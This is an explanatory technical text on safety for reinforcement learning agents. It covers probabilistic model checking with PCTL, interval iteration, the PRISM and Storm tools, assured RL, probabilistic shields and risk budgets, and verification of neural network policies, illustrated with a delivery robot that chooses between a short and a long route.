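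$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.8}\,[\,\mathrm{F}^{\le 10}\ \textit{goal}\,]$$

The formula means that, with probability at least 0.8, the robot reaches the goal within 10 steps. F stands for "finally" or "eventually", and the superscript is the time limit. Without the superscript, the robot may take any number of steps.

$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.95}\,[\,\neg\textit{RoomA}\ \mathrm{U}\ \textit{goal}\,]$$

The formula P≥0.95 [¬RoomA U Goal] means that, with probability at least 0.95, the robot reaches the goal without entering Room A first. The symbol ¬ means "not" and U means "until". A robot that never leaves its starting point fails this formula because it never reaches the goal, but it would satisfy a formula that only required it to always avoid Room A.

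$$\mathrm{R}^{\textit{hazard}}_{\le 1.5}\,[\,\mathrm{C}^{\le 20}\,]$$

"The expected number of times the robot enters the hazard in the first 20 steps is at most 1.5." R stands for an expected reward or cost and C for its cumulative total. Like CPO's constraint, this limits an expected total cost, but it does not discount later costs.

PCTL formulas can also contain other PCTL formulas. For example, an engineer can require that in every state the robot visits, the probability of a fall at the next step is at most 0.02. If the model has a separate state for "on the short route", this nested formula expresses the limit on each decision, which rules that route out.

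### One policy or all policies

Without a policy, an MDP gives no single probability for an event, because the probability depends on which actions are taken. A model checker can still compute the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce (Makarova and Abbas, 2025, *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*). For the delivery robot, the probability of at least one fall in 50 deliveries ranges from 4.9% if it always takes the long route to 92.3% if it always takes the short one.

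The highest number is the result if the agent behaves as badly as possible. If it were below 10%, every policy would be acceptable, including any that an agent might try during training. Engineers can use the lowest number to check whether an acceptable policy exists. Because the range runs from 4.9% to 92.3%, some policies meet a 10% limit and others do not.

A model checker can also prove that no policy meets a limit of 4%, which a learning algorithm could not do. CPO would keep taking recovery steps, and its engineers would not know whether the limit was impossible to meet or training was incomplete.

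Calculating the best value also produces a policy that achieves it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a planning system for underwater vehicles that collect data from a network of sensors on the seabed. In a real-world trial, its policies outperformed the existing hand-designed ones. If the goal is only to maximise or minimise the probability of reaching some state, there is always a best policy that takes the same action each time it is in a given state, so it doesn't need the randomness that a cost limit can require.

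### Probabilities within a time limit

Let $x_k(s)$ be the probability that the chain reaches a target state within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is a target, whatever the value of $k$. In any other state, $x_0(s) = 0$ and

$$x_k(s) = \sum_{s'} P_{\pi}(s' \mid s)\, x_{k-1}(s').$$

To reach the target within $k$ steps, the chain has to take one step and then reach the target within the remaining $k-1$. To find the range over all policies, the model checker chooses the action with the highest or lowest value at each step instead of averaging over the policy's actions.

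For the robot with a 2% fall rate, this becomes $x_k = 0.02 + 0.98\,x_{k-1}$. The probability of at least one fall is 2% over one delivery, 3.96% over two, 18.3% over ten and 63.6% over 50. A robot whose policy exactly meets the limit used for CPO is therefore more likely than not to fall during 50 deliveries.

Now suppose the operator requires

$$\mathrm{P}_{\le 0.1}\,[\,\mathrm{F}^{\le 50}\ \textit{fallen}\,],$$

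or "the probability of a fall within 50 deliveries is at most 10%". If $f$ is the fall rate per delivery, this means $1-(1-f)^{50} \le 0.1$, so $f$ can be at most about 0.21%. The long route already uses up 0.1%. Solving $0.001 + 0.049p = 0.0021$ gives a value for $p$ of about 0.023, or roughly one short trip in 44.

| Probability of the short route | Fall rate per delivery | Expected falls in 50 deliveries | Probability of at least one fall | Expected return per delivery |
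|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.05 | 4.9% | 5.99 |
| 0.023 | 0.21% | 0.11 | 10% | 6.07 |
| 0.388 | 2.00% | 1.00 | 63.6% | 7.35 |
| 1 | 5.00% | 2.50 | 92.3% | 9.50 |

Moving from the 2% cost limit to the 10% property reduces the robot's return by about a sixth. Makarova and Abbas note that in engineering, thresholds like the 10% often come from the failure rates of a system's parts and a wider safety case. Some technical standards also specify acceptable failure rates.

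The wording of a property can also leave some risks unchecked, and this one covers only the first fall. A policy that takes the long route until it falls and the short route afterwards satisfies the property, with a 4.9% probability of a first fall, even though each later delivery carries a 5% risk. A method that searched for the highest return under this property would find such a policy if its policies could depend on past falls. To prevent this, the operator could require the same bound over the next 50 deliveries from every state, including those after a fall.

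### Probabilities without a time limit

Some properties have no deadline. Suppose the robot waits at the road crossing for a gap in the traffic. At each step it has a 90% chance of still waiting, a 9.5% chance of crossing and completing the delivery, and a 0.5% chance of a fall. The probability $x$ that it eventually delivers without a fall satisfies

$$x = 0.095 + 0.9x,$$

so $x = 0.95$.

In a larger model, each state has its own equation:

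$$x(s) = \sum_{s'} P_{\pi}(s' \mid s)\, x(s').$$

The checker sets the probability of reaching a target to 1 in target states and to 0 in states from which the chain cannot reach one. It has to find the zero-probability states before solving the equations, by tracing which states lead to which. Otherwise, a non-target state that only leads back to itself would have the equation $x = x$, which any number satisfies.

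Solving these equations directly is slow when there are millions of them, so most model checkers use value iteration. This method starts with 0 in every non-target state and applies the time-limited recursion until the numbers almost stop changing. At the crossing, the values are 0.095, 0.181, 0.257 and so on, rising towards 0.95.

It is hard to know when to stop. A typical rule is to stop when no value changes by more than a millionth in one round. Suppose the model uses much shorter time steps, so that the robot is still waiting after each step with probability 0.999999, and the remaining probability is split between success and a fall in the same proportions as before. The true answer is still 0.95, but the first round changes the value from 0 to only 0.00000095. The computation stops there, with a result that implies the robot almost never completes a delivery.

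This also happens in real programs. Quatmann and Katoen (*Sound Value Iteration*, 2018) ran two leading model checkers on a small MDP whose correct answer was 0.75. With the precision set to one millionth, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times larger than the setting suggests. A setting a hundred times stricter gave 0.7497, but neither checker reported how far this was from the correct answer.

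Interval iteration solves the problem by running the same recursion twice. One run starts from 0 and approaches the true probability from below, and the other starts from 1 and approaches it from above. The true probability always lies between them, so the checker can stop when the gap is small enough. At the original crossing, the gap after $k$ rounds is $0.9^k$, which falls below two millionths after 125 rounds. The midpoint is then within one millionth of the true probability.

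If a policy can go back and forth between two states forever, the upper run can get stuck when the checker computes the best value over all policies. Each state's value stays at 1 because it can be updated from the other state's value, which is also 1. To prevent this, the algorithm first merges such a group of states into one and keeps only the actions that lead out of it.

The method can need many rounds, such as about 300,000 for a small MDP from Quatmann and Katoen. They proposed a faster method that also tracks the probability that an attempt is still undecided. At the crossing, 9.5% of attempts succeed at the first step, 0.5% fail and 90% remain undecided. Every later step has the same odds, so 95% of the undecided attempts will also succeed, and the faster method finds the exact answer after one round. With many states, these odds differ between states, and the lowest and highest of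 them give the lower and upper bounds.

The checker decides whether a property such as "at most 10%" holds by comparing the whole interval with the threshold, as *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) describes. An interval from 0.097 to 0.098 proves the property, but one from 0.099 to 0.101 is inconclusive because it includes 0.1, so the checker needs a narrower interval.

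### PRISM, Storm and the number of states

PRISM and Storm are two of the most widely used probabilistic model checkers. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker created PRISM, whose modelling language has become a common format. A group at RWTH Aachen University released Storm as open-source software in 2017. Storm reads PRISM's language, and users can extend it with their own algorithms in Python, as the tutorial *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) shows.

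Hensel and colleagues ran Storm on 96 benchmark problems, limiting each to 30 minutes and 12 GB of memory. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the reference value by more than 0.1%.

| Setting | Correct | Wrong | Out of time or memory | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 73 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| Sound methods, such as interval iteration | 73 | 2 | 21 | 0 |
| Exact fractions | 43 | 0 | 39 | 14 |
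| Automatic choice of method | 84 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

The sound methods still gave two wrong answers. Their proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the program rounds its numbers. Using exact fractions avoids rounding, but the program then solves far fewer problems.

Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, kept the speed of ordinary arithmetic with a program that always rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value stays between them. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to verify both the algorithm and its code. One reason was that the published pseudocode for Quatmann and Katoen's method had a small omission, which caused trouble on only one of 78 benchmark models.

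The main practical limit is the number of states. According to PRISM's website, users can normally expect to handle 10 to 100 million states on a typical PC. This figure is undated, so a recent machine with more memory may handle more.

A model reaches this size quickly, because each new variable multiplies the number of states. Suppose the delivery robot moves on a grid of 400 squares, has 100 battery levels, and either carries a parcel or does not. That makes 400 × 100 × 2 = 80,000 states. Adding one pedestrian, who can be on any square, gives 32 million. A second pedestrian brings the total to 12.8 billion. With $n$ variables of $k$ values each, the model has up to $k^n$ states. Researchers call this growth state explosion. A simulated walking robot with 20 joint readings, each rounded to ten levels, would have $10^{20}$ states.

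Several techniques reduce the problem. Decision diagrams store repeated patterns in the model only once, and PRISM has used them to analyse some models with 10 to 100 billion states. An early example was a study of the Bluetooth protocol. According to the PRISM manual page *Computation engines*, decision diagrams work only if the model has a regular structure. Another technique merges states that behave identically. If the two pedestrians follow the same rules, which one stands where doesn't matter, and merging the duplicates reduces the number of states from 12.8 billion to 6.4 billion. A third technique, statistical model checking, simulates random runs of the model instead of calculating with every state. Its answers are estimates with a confidence level, like those from test runs.

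### What the proof covers

Each delivery can go four ways, since the robot can take either route and either fall or not, so fifty deliveries can unfold in $4^{50}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$. The recursion accounts for all of them in 50 steps, weighting each by its probability. A test programme could cover only a tiny fraction of them, and would probably miss rare combinations of events that the recursion includes.

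The proof doesn't predict what any single run will do. A robot that satisfies the 10% property may still fall on its first delivery. For the same reason, one bad run usually cannot explain why a property failed. Storm can instead look for the smallest part of the model's description that is enough to push the probability over the limit, which helps engineers find the cause.

The result also depends on the model's figures of 5% and 0.1%, which the checker takes as given, and on the model's states and labels. The robot's original model has no pedestrians, so the $10^{30}$ possibilities do not include a collision with one, and the robot could satisfy the 10% property while hitting a pedestrian every day. A near miss or a damaged parcel does not count either, unless the engineers have labelled it and included it in the property.

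## How can model checking restrict an agent while it learns?

If engineers run a model checker only after training and the policy fails, they have to train again. They can also model the dangerous parts of the task before training, use the model checker to calculate which behaviour keeps the risk within a limit, and forbid the rest. The agent then learns by trial and error, using only the allowed behaviour.

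### Assured Reinforcement Learning

Mason and colleagues call their three-stage version of this idea Assured Reinforcement Learning. It starts from an abstract MDP, a coarse model that merges many detailed states into one and replaces single steps with whole manoeuvres, such as "go to Room C". Engineers can write this model with only partial knowledge of the task, as long as it covers everything that appears in the constraints.

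1. The engineers build the abstract MDP and write the constraints in PCTL.
2. A search program proposes abstract policies, each of which fixes one manoeuvre for every abstract state. PRISM checks each proposal against the constraints. From the proposals that pass, the program keeps the Pareto-optimal ones, which no other safe proposal matches on every objective and beats on at least one.
3. The user picks one of these policies. The agent then learns in the full environment, without the actions that would contradict the chosen policy.

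In the first test, a robot collects six flags in a building and then heads for a goal area. Cameras watch four of the doorways, and detection ends the mission. The risk of detection depends on where in the doorway the robot crosses. At two doorways, it is 15% in the camera's direct view, 10% in partial view and 5% at the hidden edge. At the other two, it is 6% or 7% at the hidden edge and again three times as high in direct view.

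Mason and colleagues set two constraints. The robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.75, and it must collect more than two flags on average:

$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge 0.75}\,[\,\mathrm{F}\ \textit{goal}\,] \qquad \mathrm{R}_{> 2}\,[\,\mathrm{F}\ \textit{goal}\,]$$

The detailed MDP has 14,976 states, while the abstract one has 448 because it records only the robot's room or hall and its flags. The abstract MDP includes only the hidden-edge risks, since the robot should learn by itself where to cross. PRISM checked 10,000 random abstract policies out of roughly $4 \times 10^{99}$, and 14 met both constraints. Because the sample was so small, "Pareto-optimal" means only that none of the other 13 was better.

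If the chosen policy never enters Room A, the robot cannot take the action "north" from the square just outside that room. It still has to find the flags within the permitted rooms and the safest place to cross each doorway. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each flag and 1 for the goal, but if it is captured, it loses its flags and gets −1.

| Abstract policy | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward |
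|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| A | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| B | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| C | 0.78 | 4.50 |

All three restricted robots matched the probabilities that PRISM had calculated for their abstract policies. The unrestricted robot missed the 0.75 constraint. It could have behaved exactly like the robot with policy C, which earned more reward, but it did not find that behaviour in 20 million episodes. Training it for more than a billion episodes did not help. The restricted robots needed 100,000 episodes. The restriction removed mostly bad options here, so it made learning easier as well as safer.

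### A lower limit as well as an upper one

The second test is a simulated system that helps a person with dementia wash their hands. It can give a spoken prompt, and it calls a caregiver after too many mistakes. Mason and colleagues wanted the caregiver to come at least once every four days but no more than once a day. At five washes a day, the probability of calling the caregiver must be between 0.05 and 0.2 per wash. An abstract policy sets how many mistakes the person must make at each stage before the system may give a prompt. Of 10,000 random policies, 786 met the constraints.

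| Abstract policy | Probability of calling the caregiver | Distress from prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 0.0004 | 8.31 |
| A | 0.08 | 2.17 |
| B | 0.13 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.18 | 1.38 |

The unrestricted system prompted the patient constantly and almost never called anyone, because its reward penalised one call as much as 300 prompts. The restricted systems stayed within the range, but they trained for 100 million episodes, while the unrestricted system trained for one million. The restriction often prevented prompts, so the restricted systems had fewer chances to learn which voice worked best.

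With policy C, PRISM had predicted a probability of 0.17 and the trained system reached 0.18. Mason and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete learning. The main gap in their guarantee is that it assumes the agent learns the best policy the restriction allows. A flag-collecting robot that crosses two doorways at the hidden edge, with a 5% risk at each, has a 90% chance of getting through. Early in training it may cross in direct view, which lowers its chance to 0.85², or 72%, and breaks the constraint even though the robot follows the verified plan. The method therefore guarantees the final policy and only reduces the risk during training. It also depends on the engineers' initial knowledge. Mason's doctoral thesis, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (2018), describes how the system can revise that knowledge when it proves wrong.

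### Shields that block single actions

A shield works at a finer scale than an abstract policy. It checks each action just before the agent takes it and replaces the action if the risk is too high.

Alshiekh and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in 2018, for tasks in which the agent must never reach a bad state. Their shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every bad state with certainty afterwards. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a theorem that the shield makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe. The theorem assumes a correct model and a starting state from which absolute safety is possible, but the delivery robot has no such starting state.

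Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks instead of banning them. For each action $a$ in state $s$, a model checker computes $v(s,a)$, the lowest probability of failure that the agent can still achieve after taking $a$. Their δ-shield allows the action if

$$\delta \cdot v(s,a) \le \min_{a'} v(s,a').$$

With $\delta = 1$, the agent may take only the safest actions. With $\delta = 0.5$, it may take any action with up to twice the lowest risk, and with $\delta = 0$ it may take any action at all. Because each action's risk is compared with the lowest available, at least one action is always allowed, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

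The shield doesn't need to model rewards, which greatly reduces the number of states. In one Pac-Man maze, the full model has about $10^{50}$ states, because it records which dots Pac-Man has eaten. The safety model leaves out the dots and has about $10^{12}$. That is still too many for one calculation, so Jansen and colleagues used Storm to check each position separately, looked only ten steps ahead and treated the ghosts as independent. They used games in small mazes to estimate how the ghosts move. The largest shield took nearly six hours to compute.

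They then trained a simple learning agent for 300 games with and without the shield:

| Maze | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average score without | Average score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

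In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a fork-lift truck's success rate from 16% to 71%. But in the largest Pac-Man maze, the ghosts still caught the shielded Pac-Man in almost every game. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to stop several ghosts from surrounding him.

### Why small risks add up

Even with a longer horizon, the δ-shield would not bound the risk of a whole run. Suppose that before each decision, the delivery robot's shield calculates the risk of a fall over the next 50 deliveries. This risk is 4.9% if the robot always takes the long route, and 9.5% if it takes the short route now and the long route on the next 49 deliveries. Because 9.5% is less than twice the lowest risk, a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows the short route.

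The calculation gives the same answer before each later delivery, so a robot that takes the short route every time never triggers the shield, yet it has a 92.3% probability of at least one fall in 50 deliveries. Replacing the relative test with a fixed limit of 10% would also allow the short route every time, because the calculated probability is 9.5%.

The error lies in the definition of $v(s,a)$, which assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible from the next step on. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can still lead to failure with high probability. They mention the opposite assumption, that the agent will behave as badly as possible afterwards, but then the long route scores 91.9% and the short route 92.3%, so a 10% limit blocks both and the robot can't move. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $\delta$ and every limit strictly between 0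 and 1, there is an MDP in which the $\delta$-shield allows a series of choices that no safe policy would make.

### A budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem by giving the agent a risk budget. The budget $q$ is part of the state and starts at the limit $p$ for the whole run. Let $\beta(s)$ be the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state from $s$. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities $\pi(a)$ and also a new budget $q'(s')$ for every state it might reach next. The shield accepts only choices that satisfy

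$$\sum_a \pi(a) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q \quad \text{and} \quad q'(s') \ge \beta(s').$$

The left-hand condition means that the average budget can't grow. The other ensures that the agent can always keep within its new budget.

Suppose the delivery robot's probability of falling is limited to 10% across 50 deliveries. If the first trip uses the short route, the robot falls with probability 0.05, and a fallen state needs a budget of 1. This leaves a budget of $(0.10 - 0.05)/0.95$, or 5.26%, if it does not fall. Using the long route for the remaining 49 deliveries needs 4.78%, so the shield allows the trip. A second short trip would leave only 0.28% for the last 48 deliveries, which need 4.69%, so the shield blocks it. The robot may still choose the short route for the second delivery with a probability of up to about 10%, and choosing it with that maximum probability uses up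 the rest of the budget.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove two theorems. The safety theorem states that every policy in the enlarged MDP that depends only on the current state and budget reaches an unsafe state with probability at most $p$. If we stop each run at its first unsafe state, the runs that stop have a budget of 1, because $\beta$ is 1 there. The average budget never rises above $p$, so at most a fraction $p$ of runs can stop this way. This argument doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so the bound holds from the first training episode.

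By the optimality theorem, if $\beta$ is exact, the best return within the shield is also the best return of any policy that meets the limit, including those that depend on history. If $\beta$ is an upper estimate, the best return within the shield approaches this optimum as the estimate improves, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below $p$. The method uses the upper bound from interval iteration because a budget based on an underestimate might be impossible to keep.

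Both theorems require a finite MDP with known probabilities for every transition that affects safety, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call a strong assumption. Other methods relax this assumption. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transition probabilities during training. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk, and the accuracy of that estimate limits its guarantee.

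The agent also has more to learn, because it must decide how to divide its budget as well as how to act. A guarantee on each run still allows failures in training. If the limit is a 1% chance of failure per episode, an agent may fail about ten times in 1,000 episodes without violating it.

A simpler rule divides the limit into a fixed allowance for each step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) proves that if the allowances add up to $\varepsilon$, the probability of leaving the safe region during the run is at most $\varepsilon$. The proof requires the agent to start inside a safe region that a backup controller never leaves. Equal allowances are stricter than a flexible budget. Splitting 10% over 50 deliveries gives 0.2% for each one, which rules out the short route.

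### No shield can be both safe and fully permissive

The 2018 theorem guarantees that a shield for absolute safety never interferes with a safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that this guarantee does not extend to probabilistic safety. For any probability limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield can both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged.

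A variation on the delivery robot shows why. Suppose each parcel goes north or south with equal probability, and each district has a short route with a 5% risk and a long one with a 0.1% risk. The limit is 3% per delivery. A robot that takes the short route in only one district has an acceptable risk of 2.55%, but taking it in both raises the risk to 5%. The shield must therefore block the short route for a robot that would take it in both districts, in at least one of them, say the north. But on a northern delivery, this robot behaves exactly like one that takes the short route only in the north, so the shield also blocks that safe policy.

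The difficulty is that the limit applies to all possible runs together, while the shield has information about only one. It needs some assumption about what the agent would have done elsewhere. Heck and colleagues define three kinds of shield, which give these results for the robot:

| Shield | Assumption about the other district | Short trips allowed | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | The robot is as safe as possible | All, in both districts | 5% |
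| Pessimistic | The robot is as risky as possible | Up to 18% in each district | 1% |
| Saturated (one example) | The shield enforces a fixed division | All in the north, up to 18% in the south | 3% |

The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one. The pessimistic shield is safe but leaves two thirds of the permitted risk unused in this example. In the experiments by Heck and colleagues, it was no more permissive than a shield that allows only the safest actions. A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed anything more. There is always at least one such shield and usually many, so someone has to choose which safe policies to exclude.

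Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step and give no algorithm for computing one directly. Their method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions. It then goes through recorded decisions and adds each one to the shield if the riskiest policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The resulting shield depends on the order of these decisions. If the short route in the north comes first, the method accepts it and later rejects unrestricted use of the short route in the south.

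The shield can also grow during operation, but only between episodes. If it changed during a delivery, it would approve the short route wherever the parcel went, north or south, and the risk would be 5% again. Heck and colleagues report that shields built this way were much more permissive than the other safe ones. However, the method may need many recorded decisions, because each approval applies to one exact history.

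The budget method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoids the dilemma because the robot has to divide its 3% between the two outcomes before the parcel's direction is known. If it assigns 5% to the north and 1% to the south, it may take every short trip in the north and about 18% of those in the south, as in the saturated example. However, the agent must learn to work with the shield, whereas the shields of Heck and colleagues can be added to any policy.

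### Shielded agents against CPO and Lagrangian agents

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared PPO inside their shield with CPO, Lagrangian PPO and ordinary PPO. In media streaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty without using its fast setting too often. In the two colour-bomb tasks, it looks for a coloured zone on a grid with bombs, and in the two bridge tasks, it has to get past lava. Each move in these four grid tasks has a 4% or 10% chance of going in a random wrong direction.

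| Task | States in the safety model | Limit on the probability of failure | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small | 81 | 5% | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large | 900 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing (two versions) | 400 | 1% | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man | Over 100,000 | 1% | 500,000 |

The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training on every task. On the four grid tasks it earned a reward of 1, the maximum, or close to it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that CPO and Lagrangian PPO also seemed to learn the constraint, but both earned much less reward than the shielded agent on every task. Ordinary PPO learned the bridge tasks fastest because it ignored the lava and went straight ahead. The paper gives learning curves but no table of violation rates, which is enough to rank the methods but not to estimate how much safer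 the shielded agent was.

The shield also contained the exact probability of every transition relevant to safety, while CPO and Lagrangian PPO had to learn the dangers from experience. The result shows how valuable a correct model is. A fairer test of the learning methods would give all of them that model.

The short training runs were another disadvantage for CPO. A single CPO update in the original Ant-Gather experiment used four times as many steps as the whole training run on the small colour-bomb grid. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that the constrained methods may converge slowly when the limit is very strict. The tasks also differ from the simulated robots on which CPO is usually tested, because a model checker can't list the states of a body with continuous joint angles.

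Goodall's shield does work with continuous states. He reports that it had no constraint violations and earned more reward than several other safe reinforcement learning methods. The shielded agent again had an advantage, because it started with a backup controller and a region where that controller was known to be safe.

### Policy improvement under a PCTL constraint

Makarova and Abbas put the model check inside the learning algorithm. They express an agent's obligations, such as a care robot's duty to give medication after breakfast, in a deontic logic (a logic of duties and permissions), with a PCTL formula as the content of each obligation. Their algorithm starts with the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. It then goes through the states one at a time, switching to the most rewarding action that keeps the probability of satisfying the formula at or above the required $\lambda$.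 According to their theorem, the final policy meets the constraint, and no permitted change in a single state can improve it. A better policy may still exist, but reaching it would require changing the actions in several states at once. On a six-state robot grid, where the robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard with probability at least 0.85, the algorithm stopped at such a local optimum. Adding random choices helped it find the best policy, but in at most 42 of 100 runs.

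The published test appears to have the same weakness as the δ-shield, because it applies $\lambda$ to each state separately. Suppose the starting state leads to the hazard with probability 0.1 and otherwise to a second state, from which the robot always reaches the goal. With $\lambda = 0.85$, the algorithm may switch the second state to a more rewarding action that succeeds only 85% of the time. The overall probability of success then drops from 0.9 to 0.765, below the required level. Checking the formula again from the starting state after every change would prevent this, but would require one more model-checking run per change.

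## Can a trained neural network policy be verified?

The model checking described so far needs a finite list of states, with one set of action probabilities for each. Many neural network policies control systems with continuous states, such as the position and speed of a car, which can take infinitely many values and so can't all be listed. Grouping similar speeds into one state makes the list finite, but the network may output different action probabilities at different speeds within the group, so a single set of probabilities may not describe the policy there.

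Neither problem arises if the states are discrete. A model checker can then run the network on each state to get its action, without analysing the network's internals.

### Querying the network state by state

COOL-MC (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. It builds the induced Markov chain by querying the network for an action in each state the policy can reach, and Storm then checks the chain. Because the tool uses only the network's outputs, it works with networks of any architecture or depth.

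The chain can be much smaller than the MDP. In a simulated taxi task, the MDP had 8,576 states and the chain had 252. On a 10 × 10 grid where the agent had to avoid two moving obstacles, the MDP had about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain had 29 million transitions and took 52 minutes to build and four minutes to check. Gross and colleagues also succeeded on an 11 × 11 grid, where the chain had 1.77 million states, but the check failed on a 12 × 12 grid, where the chain had 3 million.

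For a random policy, this version of COOL-MC follows only the most likely action in each state. The 2024 method of Gross and Spieker, which includes every action with a positive probability, gives the correct result but produces larger models:

| Task and event | States (likeliest action / full policy) | Time in seconds | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road safely | 123 / 496 | 2.5 / 11 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
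| Crazy Climber: a collision at any time | 8,192 / 40,960 | 146 / 1,313 | 0.0 / 1.0 |
| Avoidance: a collision within 100 steps | 625 / 15,625 | 1.5 / 1,325 | 0.84 / 0.84 |

In Crazy Climber, the policy never collides if it always takes its most probable action, but it is certain to collide eventually if it samples actions from its trained probabilities. This is probably because a network's output layer usually gives every action at least a tiny probability, and with no time limit, even a tiny risk at each step can make a collision certain. These tiny probabilities are also why the full policy's chain had as many states as the whole MDP in all three tasks. Storm handled each MDP without the network in two seconds or less, so nearly all the time went into querying the network and building the chain.

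Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, applied the tool to a larger network, with four hidden layers of 512 units each, which plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. The MDP has 156,579 states, and the chain used to check for bridge failure has 27,856. Building and checking this chain took 51 seconds and gave a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails. Storm also calculated that the safest possible policy in this model has a failure probability of zero, so the trained policy is not the safest possible. Gross made up many of the model's transition probabilities, so the 3.55% does not apply to real bridges. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) also compares policies, in this case written by language models, with the best probability that any policy can achieve.

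### Bounding the network over a region of states

For continuous states, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) gives a method for computing an upper bound on the probability of failure within $k$ time steps. The method has five steps.

1. Group the states into polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides, such as rectangles or octagons.
2. For each region, calculate the lowest and highest probability with which the network chooses each action anywhere in it.
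3. Calculate which region each action leads to, making that region large enough to contain every possible next state.
4. Split any region in which some action's probability varies too much, and repeat the calculations for the pieces.
5. Combine the regions into an interval MDP, an MDP whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within ranges, and compute its largest probability of failure.

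Step 2 uses mixed-integer programming, a method for optimising a linear quantity when some variables must be whole numbers. The networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit gets a 0-or-1 variable that records which case applies, and the rest of the network is linear. A solver can then find the lowest and highest score, or logit, that the network gives each action within the region.

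The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If the delivery robot's network gives the two routes logits $z_{\text{short}}$ and $z_{\text{long}}$, the probability of the short route is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{short}}}}{e^{z_{\text{short}}} + e^{z_{\text{long}}}} .$$

Suppose the robot chooses its route based on the air temperature. Within some temperature range, the short route's logit lies between −1 and 0 and the long route's between 1 and 2. Combining the short route's highest logit with the long route's lowest gives an upper bound on $p$ of 26.9%. The opposite combination gives a lower bound of 4.7%.

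These extremes may never occur at the same temperature. If both logits rise together, with the long route's always 2 higher, the true value of $p$ is 11.9% at every temperature in the range. The robot's probability of a fall within 50 deliveries is then 29%, but the upper bound on $p$ gives 51%. If the logits rise steadily, splitting the temperature range in half narrows the bounds on $p$ to 7.6% and 18.2% in each half and lowers the bound on the probability of a fall to 39%. Further splits bring that bound closer to 29%.

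Splitting produces more regions to analyse, so Bacci and Parker stop splitting a region once no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold within it. To save time, they first query the network at 1,000 random points. If the probabilities at these points vary too much, they split the region without running the solver.

### Why the result is an upper bound

Let $x_k(B)$ be the largest probability of failure within $k$ steps from region $B$. It is 1 if $B$ contains any failure state. In any other region, $x_0(B) = 0$ and

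$$x_k(B) = \max_j \max_{P} \sum_{B'} P(B')\, x_{k-1}(B').$$

Here $j$ ranges over the pieces of $B$, and $P$ over all the probability distributions that fit the ranges for piece $j$. This is the earlier recursion for time-limited probabilities, except that it assumes the worst piece and the worst probabilities at every step. Bacci and Parker's theorem states that for every state $s$ in $B$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_s(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps}) \le x_k(B).$$

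The theorem holds because the maximum is taken over a set of possibilities that always includes the real system's behaviour. The real state lies in one of the pieces, the network's probabilities at that state lie within that piece's ranges, and the real next state lies in the region calculated for it.

If the bound is below the limit, the policy is safe within $k$ steps. A bound above the limit doesn't prove the policy unsafe, since the regions may be too coarse to prove that it is safe.

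The method requires a known environment, a finite set of actions and a fixed number of steps. It also assumes that the environment is deterministic, so the policy's choices are the only source of randomness. The delivery robot's random falls violate this assumption, though Bacci and Parker say they could easily add such random outcomes.

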